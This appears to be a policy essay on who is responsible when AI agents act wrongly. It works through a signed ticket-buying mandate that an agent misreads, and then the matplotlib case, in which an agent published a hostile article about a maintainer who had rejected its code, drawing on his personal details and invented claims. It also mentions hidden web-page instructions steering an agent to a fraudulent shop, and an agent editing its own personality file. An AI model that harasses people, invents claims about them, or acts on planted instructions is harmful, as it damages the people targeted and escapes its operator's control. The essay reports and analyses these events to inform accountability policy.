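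1. In the evening, the user types a request for two tickets together for Saturday's concert, at up to £80 each, as soon as sales open the next morning.
2. The agent restates the request in its own words and sets the limits: two tickets for Saturday, at most £160 in total, with permission ending at noon. It leaves out the word "together".
3. The user looks at this summary on a phone and approves it with a fingerprint. The phone signs it with a private key stored on the device, so any later change would show.
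4. In the morning the agent presents the mandate to a ticket seller. The seller offers two seats in different rows for £75 each and signs the offer.
5. The seller checks that the user's signature is valid, that the permission has not expired and that the offer fits the limits. If the mandate seemed unclear, the seller could ask the user to confirm.
6. The bank receives a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent made the purchase while the user was absent. The bank approves a payment of £150.

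Every check succeeds, but the user has two seats in different rows. The mandate is good evidence that the holder of the phone approved the summary. To find out what went wrong, someone would have to compare the summary with the original request, which the seller may never see. In this example, the agent misread the request and the user didn't notice. The mistake would be the user's if they had forgotten to ask for seats together. If the signed summary had included the word "together", the agent would have exceeded its instructions.

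Signing the final cart would give the user another chance to catch the mistake, because the cart would show the seat numbers. But people often approve things without reading them carefully, and a signature cannot show how carefully they read. Who pays for the mistake depends on the seller's refund policy, the user's contract with the agent's provider and consumer law, not on the mandate.

If the seller is a fraudster with no tickets, all six steps can still succeed. As in authorised payment fraud, the victim approves the payment. A fraudster could also hide instructions on a web page to steer the agent towards the fake shop. The mandate would limit the loss to £160, and could prevent it if the user had named the sellers they trusted. To prove the fraud, an investigator would need to know whether the seller ever had tickets and who received the money.

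Users may also change their minds. If the user cancels at midnight and the agent buys the tickets at nine, a valid signature from the evening before proves little without a record of the cancellation. S. 5051, a bill in the US Senate, would have the standards agency NIST identify or develop ways to verify a user's consent, limit its scope and revoke it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for an agent's unauthorised or mistaken conduct among the questions the bill leaves open.

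### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month. Its volunteer maintainers had received many poor contributions made with AI, so they began requiring that any new code have a human who can show that they understand it.

On 10 February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed replacing one function with a faster one. The proposal, copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cites tests in which the new function took 24% to 36% less time. The account's website described its owner, "MJ Rathbun", as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had set that task aside for human contributors. Shambaugh could make this decision knowing only that the contributor was an agent,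 without knowing what its operator intended.

The agent then published a 1,100-word article about Shambaugh. It had looked up his past contributions and personal information, and it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, partly based on invented details. Willison (2026) records that it posted a link under the closed proposal with the words "Judge the code, not the coder". It later apologised, but the article stayed online.

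In his first account of the incident, reproduced in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh argued that a human had probably not told the agent to publish the piece. He could not trace the operator. He explained that nobody has to register to run OpenClaw on their own machine, and no central company can switch its agents off.

### What the operator said, and what others could check

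The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a "social experiment". They wanted to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told it to look for projects, propose changes, answer comments and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". According to The Decoder, the operator denied commissioning the attack or reading it before publication, and apologised. The operator says that after the agent reported the hostile reaction, they told it only "you should act more professional".

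The operator also published SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. It also told the agent not to be an "asshole", and it contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

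In later posts on his blog, The Shamblog, under the same title as the first, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but he sets out the evidence on each side.

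The best independent evidence is the account's activity on GitHub. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. One person could hardly have kept this up by hand, so the activity is strong evidence that an agent was running. It is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because an agent given one short instruction could have left the same public record.

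The operator's copy of SOUL.md matches one that the agent had published, except that the agent's copy lacks the last few lines. This is limited confirmation, because the operator could also upload posts to the agent's blog and had a reason to play down their own part. The messages between the operator and the agent would be far better evidence, but no outsider has seen them. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server. Shambaugh had reasonably asked the operator to shut the agent down, but the deletion probably destroyed the records that could have confirmed the operator's story.

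AI companies' logs might supply some of the missing information, but the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company had a record of everything. Srinivasan (2026) describes a similar problem when agents from different providers work together, and calls on lawmakers to require records that make the agents' actions traceable before courts have to improvise.

### Ordered, foreseen, careless or hijacked

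The same article could have come from an operator who ordered the attack, one who expected it and let it happen, one who never considered the risk, or one who lost control of the agent to an outsider. The first three correspond roughly to the legal grades of intent, from purpose to negligence. The table lists the records that would help tell the four apart.

| Record | What it could show | What is available in the matplotlib case |
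|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether the operator asked for an attack or encouraged conflict | SOUL.md without its editing history, and the operator's summary of their messages |
| Permissions | Whether the agent could publish without asking | It could post on GitHub and on its own blog |
| Action logs | What the agent read and did before it published | Public GitHub activity, but no internal logs |
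| Approvals | Whether the operator saw the article first | Only the operator's denial |
| Response after notice | What the operator did on learning of the attack | A brief rebuke, by the operator's account, and six more days of running the agent |

If the operator ordered the attack, the messages would probably include a request for the article or an approval of a draft. An operator who foresaw the attack without ordering it might have written nothing so explicit, so an investigator would look for earlier hostile posts that the operator had read, or for a change the operator made to SOUL.md to provoke arguments.

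If the operator's own account is true, carelessness is the best explanation. They gave an agent a combative personality, let it publish under its own name and told it not to ask them before replying. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added others. The editing history would show who wrote which line. That would matter a good deal in judging the operator, who either chose to write "Don't stand down" into the file or failed to notice that the agent had written it.

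If someone hijacked the agent, its logs should contain the planted instruction, perhaps in a web page or comment it read shortly before the attack. Nobody has produced evidence of this in the matplotlib case, though the operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it would have read material from strangers. Even if the agent was hijacked, the operator might have been careless to let it act on strangers' text and publish the results unchecked.

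An operator's state of mind can also change after the agent acts. If the operator read the article after the complaints arrived and left it online, they knowingly accepted the continuing damage to Shambaugh, even if its publication had surprised them. The operator has not explained why they kept the agent running for six days.

Shambaugh argues that how the attack came about matters less than many people think, because harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. That is true for the person under attack, but the remedy depends on whether the operator intended it. Requiring a human to approve each post about a named person would probably have stopped a careless operator's agent, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it.

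Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, ask whether a developer, deployer or user can escape responsibility by blaming a system's autonomy. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A victim must still prove the rest of the case, including what the defendant did wrong.

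Foreseeability is often part of that. An article summarised by the Institute for Law & AI proposes that, when AI agents injure people, American courts should decide by broad category whether someone had a duty of care, then examine the detailed facts to decide whether they breached it. The proposal covers personal injury, not damage to a reputation, but the detailed facts would come from the same kinds of records of what the operator asked for, allowed and knew.

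### Objections to compulsory identification

Shambaugh wants rules that let people identify AI agents and trace them to their operators. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a more general case for identification, arguing that the law will need to establish "which AI entities did what" before it can hold anyone accountable.

If every agent carried its owner's name, websites could surveil people by connecting their medical searches with their shopping and political reading. AI Frontiers describes a proposal for IDs that would tie agents to humans without disclosing who the humans are, and recommends limits on what data the IDs collect and who may use it. A website could then see that somebody is responsible for an agent, and a court could order the ID's issuer to reveal the name after serious harm. This would protect people from prying businesses, but it would do less for a dissident whose government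 can give orders to the issuer, or for anyone whose details leak.

A related objection is that fear of exposure might deter anonymous speech, such as a whistleblower using an agent to publish documents, even if the issuer never revealed a name. One reply is that investigators can often get what they need without a public name. Shambaugh offered the operator anonymity and asked them to prove control of the agent by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. He later found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. Still, an operator who comes forward anonymously can withhold the logs, and a victim who wants compensation eventually needs to know whom to sue.

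Compulsory IDs could also strengthen large companies. Amazon sells its own AI agents, and honest labels would make competitors' agents easier to block. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, hopes that independent agents will help users get past manipulative designs and counterbalance the platforms' power. Amazon replies that shopping agents should respect a retailer's decision not to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants. Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves while limiting a dominant platform's right to turn them away. S. 5051 would have the Federal Trade Commission write access rules for different sectors, with special rules for agents affiliated with platforms.

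Finally, dishonest operators may ignore the requirement. They can copy open software, remove the ID and run the software at home. An article abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) considers agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, and proposes borrowing registration, financial responsibility and suspension from the rules for ships, aircraft and drones. Websites could help by refusing payments or posts from unregistered agents. But an unregistered agent can pose as a person, so websites might start demanding identification from everyone, including people who have never used an agent.
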